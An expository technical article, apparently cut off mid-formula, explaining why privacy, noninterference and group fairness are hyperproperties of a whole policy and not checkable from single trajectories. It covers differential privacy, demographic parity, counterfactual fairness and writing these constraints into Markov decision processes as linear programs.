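# Privacy, noninterference and group fairness as constraints on a whole policy, not on single trajectories

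## Trajectories, policies and what each can be checked for

A hyperproperty is a requirement on all of a computer system's possible runs, taken together. Most familiar requirements are simpler, and each run meets or fails them by itself. For example, if a delivery robot's speed limit is 6 km/h, one recording of it doing 8 km/h proves that it broke the limit, whatever it did on other days.

Differential privacy, noninterference and group fairness all compare what a system does on one input with what it does, or would do, on others, and a single run usually supplies only one side of the comparison. Differential privacy limits how much any one person's data can change the output of a computation. Noninterference requires that secret inputs make no difference to what an outsider observes. Group fairness, in its simplest version, requires that different groups receive a favourable decision at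 equal rates.

Finkbeiner (2023), in *Logics and Algorithms for Hyperproperties*, credits the word "hyperproperty" to a 2008 paper by Michael Clarkson and Fred Schneider, but notes that many fields had studied such requirements for much longer: noninterference goes back to Goguen and Meseguer in 1982, and robustness in engineering, the requirement that a small disturbance should not throw a system far off course, also compares one run with another. The idea has recently reached machine learning, where Rafieioskouei, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *HyPOLE*, train teams of agents on such requirements. Hyperproperties need not concern secrets or people. In *HyPOLE*'s wildfire example, for every route that a firefighting drone might take, there must be a route for a medical drone that keeps the two less than three cells apart until the firefighting drone reaches a certain cell.

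### Agents, policies and trajectories

The standard model of a learning agent's task is the Markov decision process. Sutton and Barto's textbook chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes* describes it as an interaction between an agent, which makes decisions, and an environment, which is everything the agent cannot change at will. At each time step, the agent receives a description of the current state and picks an action, and the environment returns a numerical reward and a new state. The probabilities of the next state and reward depend only on the current state and action, so the state must include anything from the past that affects them.

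One of the chapter's examples is a robot that collects empty drink cans. It has two states, battery high and battery low. It can search for cans or wait for somebody to bring one, and on a low battery it can also recharge. A search that starts on a high battery leaves the battery high with a fixed probability α and otherwise runs it down to low. A search on a low battery may drain it completely, and then somebody has to rescue the robot, at a penalty equal to the reward for three cans.

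A trajectory is a record of what happens in one run (state, action, reward, next state and so on). The verification literature uses "trace", "path" or "execution" for roughly the same thing.

A policy is the rule by which the agent chooses its actions. The survey *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models* (2026) defines it in general form as a function that takes the history so far and returns a probability for each possible action. The survey applies this definition to agents built on language models, whose actions are mostly text. Gerlach, Winkler and colleagues (2026), in *Tractable Hyperproperties for MDPs*, call the same object a scheduler and also let it use memory and randomness.

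A policy covers situations that may never come up. The can-collecting robot's policy specifies what the robot does when its battery is low, but if the battery stays high all day, that day's trajectory doesn't show that behavior. An overseer often has many trajectories but no usable description of the policy. A language-model agent's policy, for example, amounts to the model's parameters, and nobody can simply read off from them what the agent would do in a new situation.

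### Requirements that one trajectory can break

A policy running in its environment can produce different trajectories depending on the inputs it receives and on chance. For many purposes, the set S of all these possible trajectories can be treated as the system itself.

A trace property is also a set of trajectories, T, containing the acceptable ones. The system satisfies the property when all its trajectories are in T, that is, when S ⊆ T. *Defining Liveness* (Alpern and Schneider, 1985) used this definition for concurrent programs. The definition is restrictive because membership in T depends on "each element alone" (Schneider, *Enforceable Security Policies*, 2000), not on what else is in the set.

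Physical limits fit the definition well. *Safety-Gymnasium* (2023), a collection of simulated tasks for agents that must learn within limits, computes the speed of a robot on a plane as v = √(vₓ² + v_y²) and assigns a cost of 1 at every step where v exceeds the limit, and 0 otherwise. It also assigns a cost when the robot enters a hazardous area. A newer benchmark, *CRAX* (2026), likewise assigns costs for exceeding a speed limit and for leaving the permitted region. In each case the cost depends only on the current state and action, so anyone with the log can compute it line by line. T is then the set of trajectories whose cost is zero at every step.

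A strict speed limit or keep-out zone is also a safety property, meaning a trace property whose every violation can be seen in a finite initial part of the trajectory. Under Alpern and Schneider's definition, every trajectory outside T has some step i such that all possible continuations of its first i steps are also outside T. The bad event must therefore happen at an identifiable point, and nothing afterwards can repair it. If a robot breaks the speed limit at step 40, its trajectory stays outside T however slowly it moves from then on.

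Safety properties can depend on what has already happened. "Send no message after reading a file" allows sending until the agent reads a file. Schneider specifies this rule with a two-state automaton that records whether a file has been read and rejects any send once one has. If the designer adds the automaton's state to the agent's own, the rule again becomes a set of states to avoid. *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes that this works for any safety requirement expressible in a standard temporal logic. Current work on shields, components that restrict an agent's actions to keep it safe, uses the same idea. In *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026), an automaton recognises the bad beginnings, and a violation occurs exactly when it reaches a final state after finitely many steps.

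Not every trace property is a safety property. For example, "every request eventually gets a reply" can't be shown to fail at any finite point, because the reply may still come. An overseer would have to watch forever to be sure of a violation, but would need to watch only one trajectory. Privacy and fairness constraints raise a separate difficulty, which is how many trajectories the overseer has to compare.

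A cost budget can constrain either single trajectories or the whole policy, depending on how it is applied. *CRAX*, like much of safe reinforcement learning, allows costs up to a budget instead of requiring zero cost. If each run has its own budget, the rule is still a safety property, because costs only add up and a run that exceeds its budget can't get back under it. If the budget applies to the average over all runs, one run can have a high cost as long as the others have low enough costs, so the log of that run alone can't show whether the policy meets the rule.

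### Requirements on the whole set

Clarkson and Schneider's *Hyperproperties* (2009) makes the same point about the response times of a computer service. The requirement that the mean response time in each run be under a second is a trace property. If the mean is instead taken over all runs, no set of acceptable trajectories can express the requirement, because whether a slow run is acceptable depends on how fast the other runs are.

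Their remedy is the hyperproperty, a set H of sets of trajectories. Each member of H is the complete behaviour of one permitted system, so a system with trajectory set S satisfies H when S ∈ H. A trace property, by contrast, only requires each trajectory in S to belong to a set of permitted trajectories.

Any requirement on single trajectories can also be expressed as a hyperproperty. For a trace property T, that hyperproperty is the powerset of T, the set of all its subsets. S belongs to the powerset exactly when S ⊆ T, which was the original condition. A speed limit is therefore a hyperproperty too, though a degenerate one. *A temporal logic of security* (Koleini, Clarkson and Micinski, 2013) shows the same translation for formulas. Formulas in its logic, HyperLTL, can refer to several trajectories at once, and writing "for all paths" in front of a single-trajectory requirement translates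 it into HyperLTL.

Any requirement on a set of trajectories is a hyperproperty, as Clarkson and Schneider say, so calling privacy a hyperproperty tells us little unless we also show that it is not the powerset of some trace property. A very small example is enough to show this.

### One secret bit

Suppose an agent receives one secret bit h and publishes one action a, which is also 0 or 1. The constraint is that an outsider who sees a must learn nothing about h. The agent has only four possible deterministic policies.

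| Policy | Trajectory when h = 0 | Trajectory when h = 1 | Does a reveal h? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copy h | h=0, a=0 | h=1, a=1 | Yes |
| Negate h | h=0, a=1 | h=1, a=0 | Yes |
| Always 0 | h=0, a=0 | h=1, a=0 | No |
| Always 1 | h=0, a=1 | h=1, a=1 | No |

Suppose the overseer finds "h=1, a=1" in the log. The copying policy, which leaks the secret completely, produces this trajectory, but so does the policy that always publishes 1, which leaks nothing. The overseer therefore cannot tell from this entry whether the policy leaks, even though the published value equals the secret, because the match could be a coincidence. Each of the other three trajectories also appears in the table twice, once for a policy that leaks and once for a policy that does not.

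No trace property can therefore express the constraint. Both constant policies satisfy it, so a set T that expressed it would have to contain all their trajectories, and together they produce all four. T would then also admit the copying policy, which violates the constraint. Four trajectories give 2⁴ = 16 trace properties, and none of them works. They also give 2¹⁶ = 65,536 hyperproperties, including one that contains the two constant policies and excludes copy and negate.

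*A General Theory of Composition for Trace Sets* (McLean, 1994) argued that secrecy is a requirement on a system's whole set of trajectories, fourteen years before such requirements were named hyperproperties. A system that can produce every conceivable trajectory keeps its secrets, because any public behaviour is compatible with any secret input. If trajectories are removed until only those remain in which each secret input reappears one step later as public output, the system becomes insecure, even though every remaining trajectory also belonged to the secure system. McLean concluded that such requirements are "sets of trace sets". Schneider drew the practical conclusion that whether information flows from one variable to another in a given run depends partly on the values the variables take in other possible runs.

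Checking whether a randomised policy keeps h secret requires the probabilities of its trajectories as well as the set of possible ones. Suppose one policy ignores h and publishes the result of a fair coin toss, while another publishes h nine times out of ten and its opposite otherwise. Both can produce all four trajectories, but only the first keeps h secret. Clarkson and Schneider stay within their framework by writing the transition probabilities into the states, so that two systems with different probabilities have different sets of trajectories. Gerlach and colleagues compare the probabilities directly, for example by checking whether a system reaches a given target with the same probability from two different starting states. With h = 0 and h = 1 as the starting states and a = 1 as the target, the probabilities are 0.5 and 0.5 for the first policy, and 0.1 and 0.9 for the second.

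A single trajectory cannot show whether a policy leaks the secret, even if the log records how probable each action was when the agent took it. The entry "h=1, a=1, chosen with probability 0.9" fits the leaky policy, but it also fits a policy that publishes 1 with probability 0.9 whatever the secret is. Telling the two apart requires the probability of publishing 1 when h=0, which a run with h=1 does not record.

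### What a single trajectory can establish

The general claim is that, for each of these constraints, any given trajectory could come from a system that satisfies the constraint and also from one that violates it.

A single decision cannot show whether a policy satisfies privacy, noninterference or group fairness. Suppose an agent received input x and gave output y, and at least one other output was possible. A policy that gives y for every input could have produced this trajectory, and it satisfies all three constraints because it reveals nothing about anyone's data and treats all groups alike. A policy that gives y only for x, or only for members of the group x comes from, could also have produced the trajectory, but it breaks the constraint. For example, a bank that rejected one applicant may reject everyone, or it may reject only members of that applicant's group.

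For differential privacy, the claim nearly restates the definition. Differential privacy is a property of mechanisms, which are procedures that turn data into published output, and it is measured by how the output changes when one record changes. *Big data, differential privacy, and national statistical organisations* (2026) warns against the common belief that it is a particular technique for protecting data. The terms "private" and "not private" therefore apply to the procedure that produced a table of figures, not to the table itself.

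One trajectory can prove that a system breaks a physical limit, such as a speed limit, but it can't prove that the system obeys the limit, because the system may speed on other occasions. For privacy, noninterference and group fairness, one trajectory can't prove that a system violates the constraint or that it satisfies it.

The claim assumes that the overseer cannot rule out policies in advance. Somebody who already knows that the agent either copies h or always publishes 0 learns from "h=1, a=1" that it copies. The claim also applies only to single trajectories. Together, "h=0, a=0" and "h=1, a=1" rule out both constant policies, so copying is the only one of the four deterministic policies that remains. This inference assumes that the policy is deterministic, since the coin-tossing policy, given each secret once, produces the same pair a quarter of the time. A single trajectory may also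 be long. A lending agent's record for one year can contain thousands of decisions on different applicants, which allow many of the comparisons that a record of one decision does not.

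## Noninterference, differential privacy and group fairness stated exactly

Noninterference has several formal versions, which differ mainly in how they treat outputs that vary for reasons other than the secret, such as a coin toss.

### Noninterference in deterministic systems

In the original version, from Goguen and Meseguer's *Security Policies and Security Models* (1982), some users of a computer hold high clearances and others hold low ones. Deleting every command that the high users issue must leave everything the low users see unchanged. Clarkson and Schneider state this as a condition on the system's set of trajectories S:

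For every t in S, there is a t′ in S such that secret(t′) is empty and public(t′) = public(t).

Here secret(t) is the sequence of secret inputs in t, and public(t) is the sequence of public inputs and outputs. The system must also be deterministic.

Suppose a scheduling assistant offers strangers a free slot in its owner's diary. The owner's private entries are the secret commands, and the slots offered are the public outputs. The assistant offers Monday when the diary is empty, and Tuesday when the owner has entered a medical appointment for Monday. These two trajectories prove a violation of noninterference, because their public inputs are the same and only one contains a secret command, yet their public outputs differ. They would not prove a violation if the assistant could pick days at random. The definition is so strict that any assistant that avoids double-booking violates it.

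Deleting the secret makes little sense for an agent that always has one, such as a lending agent that always receives the applicant's income. Other versions therefore compare two runs with different secrets. Coenen, Finkbeiner and colleagues (2020), in *Verifying Hyperliveness*, require that any two trajectories with the same inputs apart from the secret h also have the same public outputs. Observational determinism is a close relative, in which the secret can be part of the starting state:

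For every t and t′ in S, if t and t′ start in states that look the same to an outsider, then t and t′ look the same throughout.

Two trajectories violate observational determinism if they look the same at the start and different later. The difference appears after finitely many steps and nothing later in either trajectory can remove it, so observational determinism is a 2-safety hyperproperty. In general, a hyperproperty is k-safety if every system that violates it can produce some set of at most k finite trajectories that no satisfying system can produce. For example, a speed limit is 1-safety because a single trajectory that exceeds the limit is enough to show a violation.

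Clarkson and Schneider also give an example for larger k. A system splits a secret into k shares, and anyone who holds all k can rebuild it. The system may reveal some shares, but across all its runs it must never reveal all of them. If each run reveals one share, an overseer needs k runs to prove a violation. If the rule has to cover every possible number of shares, no fixed number of runs is enough, although some finite set of runs still proves each violation.

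Definitions also differ on whether silence counts as an output. Clarkson and Schneider's version of observational determinism compares two trajectories only up to the length of the shorter one, so an agent that hangs whenever its secret bit is 1 can satisfy it. *Nonmalleable Progress Leakage* (Cecchetti, 2025) describes a phone app that shows nearby attractions on a map. Its map-drawing code receives the user's exact location but is allowed to send the server only the region. Malicious code could still leak the location by hanging only when the user is in certain places.

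Progress-sensitive noninterference forbids leaks through silence. When two runs have the same public inputs, every finite beginning of one must look like some beginning of the other. Progress-insensitive noninterference requires only that, for any two such beginnings, one look like a beginning of the other, which allows a run to stop early. Many tools enforce only the progress-insensitive version, Cecchetti notes, because the progress-sensitive one severely restricts even simple loops that might never end. Leaks through silence are also harder to prove from observation, because no finite trajectory shows that a quiet run will never produce another output.

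### Noninterference when outputs vary

Observational determinism rejects some systems that leak nothing, such as the coin-tossing policy from the one-bit example. Two runs of that policy can look the same at the start, but one can end with a=0 and the other with a=1, which counts as a violation.

Generalised noninterference allows such variation:

For every t₁ and t₂ in S, there is a t₃ in S such that secret(t₃) = secret(t₁) and public(t₃) = public(t₂).

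In other words, every secret input must be compatible with every public behaviour. The coin-tossing policy passes because it can produce all four combinations of h and a. The copying policy fails because, if t₁ is "h=1, a=1" and t₂ is "h=0, a=0", then t₃ would have to be "h=1, a=0", which the policy never produces.

An overseer who only watches the system cannot establish this failure, because however many runs lack "h=1, a=0", the next one might produce it. As Coenen and colleagues explain, adding the missing third trajectory for each offending pair makes any violating set satisfy generalised noninterference. The property is therefore a hyperliveness property, meaning that any finite set of finite trajectories could have come from some system that satisfies it. An overseer who can read the agent's code may be able to establish the failure, since the code may show that no run ever produces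 t₃.

Generalised noninterference is also too weak for many purposes. The leaky policy that publishes h nine times out of ten satisfies it, yet anyone who sees a can guess h with 90% accuracy.

Probabilistic noninterference closes this gap by comparing probabilities. For any two starting states s₁ and s₂ that look the same to an outsider, and for every finite sequence o of public events, it requires

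Pr(o | s₁) = Pr(o | s₂).

The leaky policy fails because its probability of publishing 1 depends on h. Clarkson and Schneider show that a finite set of trajectories can serve as a counterexample if the system has finitely many states and the trajectories record the transition probabilities. With infinitely many states, the probability of a single public sequence may be a sum over infinitely many trajectories, in which case no finite set can serve as a counterexample.

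All these versions forbid every leak of the kind they cover, but many useful programs need to leak a little. A password checker, for example, has to reveal whether a guess was right. *An Information-Flow Perspective on Algorithmic Fairness* (Teuber and Beckert, 2023) measures such a leak by an attacker's chance of naming the secret in a single try. Suppose the password is 1, 2 or 3 with equal probability. A blind guess succeeds with probability 1/3. An attacker who first enters one number into the checker finds the password with probability 1/3 and otherwise has two candidates left, so the chance of then naming it correctly rises to 1/3 × 1 + 2/3 × 1/2 = 2/3.

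### Differential privacy

Differential privacy permits a leak too, but limits how much of it can concern any one person. Let M be a mechanism, and call two datasets x and y neighbours if they differ in one person's record. M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for all neighbours x and y and every set E of possible outputs,

Pr[M(x) ∈ E] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(y) ∈ E] + δ.

The inequality holds in both directions because x and y can swap places. When δ = 0, this is called pure differential privacy. In that case, if ε = 0.1, no output can be more than about 1.105 times as likely on one dataset as on its neighbour. If ε and δ are both zero, neighbours have identical output distributions. Changing one record at a time can turn any dataset into any other, so the output distribution is then the same for every dataset. This is probabilistic noninterference with the whole dataset as the secret, and it makes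 the output useless for statistics.

Even with a small slack δ, a mechanism that satisfies differential privacy can sometimes reveal the whole dataset. Gilbert and McMillan (2018), in *Property Testing for Differential Privacy*, describe a mechanism that outputs 0 with probability 1 − δ and otherwise outputs a unique identifier of the dataset. This mechanism satisfies the definition with ε = 0, but it identifies the dataset with probability δ. They therefore recommend thinking of δ as extremely small, around 10⁻⁸, and of ε as around 0.1.

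Randomised response, a survey technique for embarrassing questions, is one of the simplest differentially private mechanisms. Each respondent tosses a coin and answers truthfully if it lands tails. If it lands heads, they toss again and say yes for heads and no for tails. They therefore give the true answer with probability 1/2 + 1/4 = 3/4.

| True answer | Probability of saying yes | Probability of saying no |
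|---|---|---|
| Yes | 3/4 | 1/4 |
| No | 1/4 | 3/4 |

In each of the two probability columns, the larger number is three times the smaller, so e^ε = 3 and ε = ln 3 ≈ 1.10, with δ = 0.

Either answer is possible under either secret, so a respondent who said yes can always attribute that answer to the coin. The same holds for the coin-tossing policy (ε = 0) and the leaky policy (ε = ln 9, about 2.20).

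A single answer still carries some information. Suppose one respondent in ten would truthfully say yes. After hearing a yes, an observer should raise the probability that the respondent's true answer is yes from 10% to 25%, and after hearing a no, lower it to about 3.6%. Either answer changes the observer's odds by at most a factor of three, whatever the observer believed beforehand. The survey can still be used to estimate the fraction p of people who would truthfully say yes, because the expected share of yes answers is 1/4 + p/2. For example, a 30% share of yes answers gives an estimate of 10% for p.

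A mechanism whose output depends on the data must be random to satisfy ε-differential privacy. Suppose a deterministic mechanism gives different outputs on two datasets. If we change one dataset into the other one record at a time, the output must change at some step. The output just before that step has probability 1 on one dataset and 0 on its neighbour, and no finite ε allows that ratio.

The strength of the guarantee depends on what counts as one record. A film recommender might protect single ratings, which hides whether somebody watched a particular film but not their general taste for westerns. It might instead protect each person's whole viewing history, which is a much stronger guarantee.

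Differential privacy limits only the difference that a person's participation makes to a study's results, so others can still learn about that person from the results. Watson (2026), in *From Statistical Disclosure Control to Fair AI*, starts from Dalenius's 1977 aim that access to a database should reveal nothing about a person that one could not learn without it. No useful study can achieve this. If a study shows that smoking causes cancer, an insurer learns something about every known smoker, including those who never took part.

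### Private training and private use

The inequality can apply to the algorithm that trains a policy or to the policy itself, and the two guarantees protect different people.

When the training algorithm is the mechanism, its input is the training data and its output is the policy. The guarantee then covers everyone whose records were in the training data. It still holds whatever anyone later does with the policy, as long as they don't use the training data again, because processing a differentially private output cannot weaken the guarantee.

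Differentially private training does not protect the people whose data the policy reads when it is used. A shift-scheduling policy might come from a perfectly private training algorithm and still give the early shift to every employee with a certain illness. Colleagues who see the rota could then work out who is ill.

Cundy and Ermon (2020), in *Privacy-Constrained Policies via Mutual Information Regularized Policy Gradients*, address this run-time problem. They divide the state at time t into a sensitive part uₜ, such as an employee's medical status, and a non-sensitive part xₜ. An adversary sees the action aₜ and tries to infer uₜ. The constraint is that the mutual information I(aₜ; uₜ) stay below a chosen bound, where

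I(aₜ; uₜ) = the average of log [Pr(uₜ | aₜ) / Pr(uₜ)].

This is the average amount an ideal adversary learns about uₜ from the action. It is zero exactly when the action and the sensitive state are independent.

Removing uₜ from the policy's inputs does not guarantee this, because xₜ may be correlated with it. An employee's availability and past performance can reveal an illness even when illness is not an input. However, an agent that acts over time has options that a one-off decision lacks. In Cundy and Ermon's scheduling example, the agent could buy equipment that lets ill employees work any shift, so the rota would no longer need to depend on illness.

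The bound also depends on what the adversary sees. A month of rotas can reveal more than one day's, so I(aₜ; uₜ) may be small while the mutual information between all the actions and uₜ is large.

Mutual information averages over the population, whereas ε measures the worst case. Randomised response has ε = ln 3 regardless of who answers, but its mutual information is about 0.19 bits if half the respondents would truthfully say yes and only 0.07 bits if a tenth would. A policy can therefore have low mutual information and still expose the few people with a rare condition, for whom the worst case matters more than the average.

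Training and use overlap when an agent keeps learning on the job. Consider an agent that treats one patient per episode and improves its policy as it goes. It uses each patient's data to treat that patient and also to treat later ones. Applying ordinary differential privacy to all its actions would defeat the purpose, since a patient's treatment has to depend on that patient's condition. Joint differential privacy, which Vietri and colleagues brought to reinforcement learning in 2020, therefore leaves out the patient's own treatment. In Cundy and Ermon's statement of the constraint, two series of episodes differ only in episode t, and for every possible sequence of actions in the other episodes,

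log Pr(actions outside episode t) − log Pr′(actions outside episode t) ≤ ε,

where Pr and Pr′ are the probabilities under the two series. Even if all the other patients pooled their treatments, they would learn little about patient t.

Cundy and Ermon wrote in 2020 that, to their knowledge, there was no standard definition of differential privacy for reinforcement learning in general. Another version they describe protects the reward function instead of people's records. Anyone who calls a policy "differentially private" should therefore specify the mechanism, the records and the observer.

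### Demographic parity and equal opportunity

If an episode lasts one step and the sensitive state is a person's group, then requiring zero mutual information is the same as requiring demographic parity, as Cundy and Ermon prove. Let A be the group (0 or 1), and let D = 1 stand for the favourable decision. Demographic parity is the equation

Pr(D=1 | A=0) = Pr(D=1 | A=1).

Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, propose to compare only people who merit the favourable decision. Let Y = 1 if an applicant would repay a loan. Equal opportunity requires

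Pr(D=1 | A=0, Y=1) = Pr(D=1 | A=1, Y=1).

Their stricter condition, equalised odds, also requires equal approval rates among the applicants who would not repay.

The same decisions can satisfy one definition and violate another. Suppose 60 of the 100 applicants in group 0 and 30 of the 100 in group 1 would repay, and the bank can tell which ones.

| Policy | Loans in group 0 | Loans in group 1 | Demographic parity | Equal opportunity |
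|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lend to everyone who would repay | 60, all to repayers | 30, all to repayers | No (60% and 30%) | Yes (100% and 100%) |
| Lend to the 45 best risks in each group | 45, all to repayers | 45, of which 30 to repayers | Yes (45% and 45%) | No (75% and 100%) |
| Lend to repayers in group 0 and defaulters in group 1 | 30, all to repayers | 30, none to repayers | Yes (30% and 30%) | No (50% and 0%) |
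| Lend to half of each group by lottery | 50, about 30 to repayers | 50, about 15 to repayers | Yes (50% and 50%) | Yes (50% and 50%) |

Hardt and colleagues raise two objections to demographic parity, and the table illustrates both. When repayment rates differ between groups, demographic parity rules out lending to exactly those who would repay. It also accepts the policy that picks good risks in one group and bad risks in the other. Hardt and colleagues point out that this can happen without malice if the bank has little data on one group and chooses almost blindly there.

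Equal opportunity avoids both problems but depends on Y, which may itself reflect past discrimination. Kusner, Loftus and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Fairness*, describe a city that predicts crime from arrest records. Police have made more arrests in some neighbourhoods because they patrolled them more heavily. Y therefore records who was caught rather than who broke the law, and equalising rates among people with the same Y does not correct that distortion.

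When decisions have later effects, the definitions need a version for whole policies. Wen, Bastani and Topcu (2019), in *Fairness with Dynamics*, give each state s and action a a value ρ(s, a) that measures how good the outcome is for the individual. In their lending example, ρ is 1 when the bank offers a loan and 0 otherwise. Demographic parity becomes

E[ρ(s, a) | majority] = E[ρ(s, a) | minority],

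where each average runs over the states that members of the group pass through and the actions that the policy takes there, with later steps counting for less. A refusal may push an applicant towards more expensive credit and lower the chance of repaying a future loan, so early decisions change the states that later decisions have to deal with. In practice, Wen and colleagues often allow the two averages to differ by a small tolerance.

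All these equations compare averages over different sets of people, not what would have happened to a particular applicant had they belonged to the other group. Teuber and Beckert give a minimal example. Let g be an applicant's group and u some other feature, each equally likely to be 1 or 2 and independent of the other. A program approves the applicant exactly when g = u. It approves half of each group, so demographic parity holds, but changing g alone would flip the decision for every applicant.

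This program violates noninterference with the group as the secret. Conversely, Teuber and Beckert prove that noninterference implies demographic parity, but only if the group is independent of the program's other inputs. This condition often fails for real data. For example, a lender that ignores ethnicity and decides by postcode satisfies noninterference with ethnicity as the secret input, but may still approve one ethnic group far more often than another.

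Whether a policy satisfies demographic parity therefore depends partly on who applies. Lending to everyone who would repay violates demographic parity in the table above, but would satisfy it in a town where both groups repay equally often. Noninterference and differential privacy, by contrast, must hold for every relevant pair of inputs, however rarely those inputs occur.

A finite record of decisions cannot strictly refute demographic parity either. Clarkson and Schneider classify a limit on the mean response time over all runs as hyperliveness, because enough quick responses can always lower the mean. Similarly, enough later decisions in the other direction would equalize approval rates. An unequal record does make a violation more probable, by an amount that has to be estimated statistically.

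### Individual and counterfactual fairness

Individual fairness requires that the decisions on two people i and j be similar if d(i, j), a measure of how different they are, is small. For a randomised policy, this means that each decision has a similar probability for both people. The structure is close to that of differential privacy, with similar people in place of neighbouring datasets. If the policy is deterministic, two similar people with different decisions are enough to show that it violates this requirement. Hardt and colleagues note that a suitable measure can be hard to find. A bank, for example, would have to decide how many years of employment make up for a missed payment.

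Counterfactual fairness, which Kusner and colleagues introduced, compares a person with the same person in a world where their group had been different. Changing only the group entry in the application form and running the policy again may not be enough, because a person's group may influence much else on the form. *A Proof System with Causal Labels (Part II)* (2025) gives the example of whether a loan applicant's probability of approval would have been the same had the applicant been a woman. To answer this, we would need to know how gender affects the applicant's other features, such as income.

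The definition therefore needs a causal model. This consists of background variables U, which nothing in the model causes, and equations that compute every other variable from U and from one another. Let X stand for a person's observed features other than the group. A decision rule is counterfactually fair if, for every x, every pair of groups a and a′, and every decision y,

Pr(D_{A←a}(U) = y | X=x, A=a) = Pr(D_{A←a′}(U) = y | X=x, A=a).

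D_{A←a′}(U) is the decision that results when we intervene to set the group to a′ and use the equations to recompute everything that depends on it. Both sides condition on the same facts because both concern the same person.

Kusner and colleagues illustrate the idea with car insurance. Aggressive drivers have more accidents and tend to prefer red cars. Members of one group also tend to prefer red cars, but are no more aggressive than anyone else. To put simple numbers on this, let U be aggressiveness, let X = A + U be the preference for red cars, and let the expected cost of accidents equal U. Take a driver with A = 1 and X = 3. The calculation has three steps:

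1. Infer the background from the facts: U = 3 − 1 = 2.
2. Set the group to the other value: A = 0.
3. Recompute the rest: X = 0 + 2 = 2.

An insurer that charges X would charge this driver 3 in the actual world and 2 in the counterfactual one, so its pricing is unfair even though it never looks at the driver's group. An insurer that charges X − A would charge 2 in both worlds, so its pricing is fair, but it has to use the driver's group to remove the group's influence on X.

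The example also shows that counterfactual fairness differs from noninterference on the program's inputs. Altering only the entry for A changes the price X − A but not the price X, so X satisfies noninterference and X − A violates it.

Researchers disagree about how counterfactual fairness relates to demographic parity. *Counterfactual Fairness Is Not Demographic Parity, and Other Observations* (2024) rejects a claim that the two are basically the same. Teuber and Beckert's program that approves when g = u shows that they can differ. If the group has no effect on u, the program satisfies demographic parity, but it isn't counterfactually fair because changing an applicant's group reverses the decision.

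Counterfactual fairness requires a causal model, and Kusner and colleagues acknowledge that specifying the model's equations is a strong assumption. Hardt and colleagues had shown a year earlier that criteria without a causal model are also limited. Demographic parity and equal opportunity depend only on how often each combination of group, decision and outcome occurs. Two situations can have the same frequencies but different causal structures, in which different decisions seem fair, and no test that uses only the frequencies can distinguish them. Two auditors with the same complete records but different causal models could therefore disagree about counterfactual fairness, and they could not determine from the records who was right.

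### What counts as a counterexample

The table sets out the evidence that would refute each constraint.

| Constraint | What it compares | What a counterexample consists of | Do probabilities matter? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goguen and Meseguer's noninterference | A run with secret commands and the same run without them | Two finite trajectories, if the system is deterministic | No |
| Observational determinism | Any two runs that look the same at the start | Two finite trajectories | No |
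| Generalised noninterference | The secret inputs of one run and the public behaviour of another | Two trajectories and a proof that the required third cannot occur | No |
| Probabilistic noninterference | Distributions of public behaviour under different secrets | A public sequence with two different probabilities | Yes |
| Differential privacy | Output distributions on neighbouring inputs | Two neighbouring inputs and a set of outputs whose probabilities break the inequality | Yes |
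| Demographic parity | Approval rates of groups in a population | Two unequal rates | Yes |
| Equal opportunity | Approval rates among the people in each group who merit approval | Two unequal rates, given a trusted record of who merits approval | Yes |
| Individual fairness | Decisions on two similar people | The two people and their decisions, given a measure of similarity | Only if the policy is randomised |
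| Counterfactual fairness | Decisions on one person under two values of the group | A person whose decision would change, given a causal model | Usually, because the background variables are uncertain |

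## Writing the constraints into a Markov decision process

Before an agent can learn under a constraint, somebody has to write it in terms of the states, actions and rewards of a Markov decision process. This is easy for physical limits, but demographic parity needs one extra assumption. Noninterference and limits on leakage generally turn a problem that computers solve quickly into one with no known fast method.

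### Forbidden states and capped costs

The simplest way to represent a keep-out zone is to mark some states as forbidden and remove every action that might lead into one. The alternative is a constrained Markov decision process, which has costs as well as rewards. As Song, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Group Fairness in Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning*, define it, the agent may use any policy whose expected total of each cost C stays within a tolerance θ:

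E[C(s₀, a₀) + γC(s₁, a₁) + γ²C(s₂, a₂) + …] ≤ θ.

The discount factor γ is a number below 1 that makes later steps count for less. The task is to find the permitted policy with the highest expected reward. If C is 1 whenever a robot exceeds its speed limit and 0 otherwise, θ caps the expected discounted number of steps the robot spends speeding.

This cap is a requirement on the whole policy, like Clarkson and Schneider's limit on mean response time over all runs. So being hyperproperties does not by itself make privacy and fairness hard to write down. Expected cost is easy to handle because each step adds an amount that depends only on the current state and action. The policy therefore affects the total only through how often it produces each state-action pair.

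### Occupancy measures

The occupancy measure records these frequencies. For a given policy, it is

λ(s, a) = (1 − γ) Σₜ γᵗ Pr(sₜ = s, aₜ = a),

where the factor 1 − γ makes all the entries add up to 1. If γ = 0.9, the first step has weight 0.1, the second 0.09 and the third 0.081. Suppose a robot speeds with probability 1/2 on the first step and never again. The entries for speeding then add up to 0.05, and the expected discounted cost is 0.05 / (1 − 0.9) = 0.5.

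In general, the expected total cost is the sum of C(s, a)λ(s, a) over all states and actions, divided by 1 − γ. Both this cost and the expected reward are linear in λ. We can recover the policy from λ because the probability of action a in state s is λ(s, a) divided by the sum of λ(s, a′) over all actions a′.

Not every table of non-negative numbers is an occupancy measure. An agent can only be in a state if it started there or arrived from somewhere, so for every state s′,

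Σₐ λ(s′, a) = (1 − γ)μ(s′) + γ Σₛ,ₐ λ(s, a)P(s′ | s, a),

where μ is the distribution of starting states and P gives the transition probabilities. These equations are linear too. The tables that satisfy them form a polytope, a solid with flat faces, and its corners belong to deterministic policies, as *The Geometry of Memoryless Stochastic Policy Optimization in Infinite-Horizon POMDPs* (2021) recalls. Finding the best policy therefore means maximising a linear function over a polytope. This is a linear program, which computers can solve in polynomial time. Each capped cost only adds one more linear inequality.

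### The fairness linear program

Wen and colleagues use this method to impose demographic parity on a lender. In their loan model, an applicant's state consists of their group z and two numbers, α and β, which are roughly counts of past repayments and defaults. The bank estimates the probability of repayment as α/(α + β). A repaid loan adds 1 to α and a default adds 1 to β. A refusal adds a fixed amount τ to β, because the applicant may turn to more expensive credit. For example, the estimate for an applicant with α = 8 and β = 2 is 80%. It rises to 82% after a repayment and falls to 73% after a default, or to 76% after a refusal if τ is 0.5.

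The bank's reward R is its expected profit minus a penalty for risk. The applicant's outcome ρ is 1 for a loan and 0 for a refusal. With p_z as the share of people in group z, the program is as follows:

- Maximise Σ λ(s, a)R(s, a) / (1 − γ).
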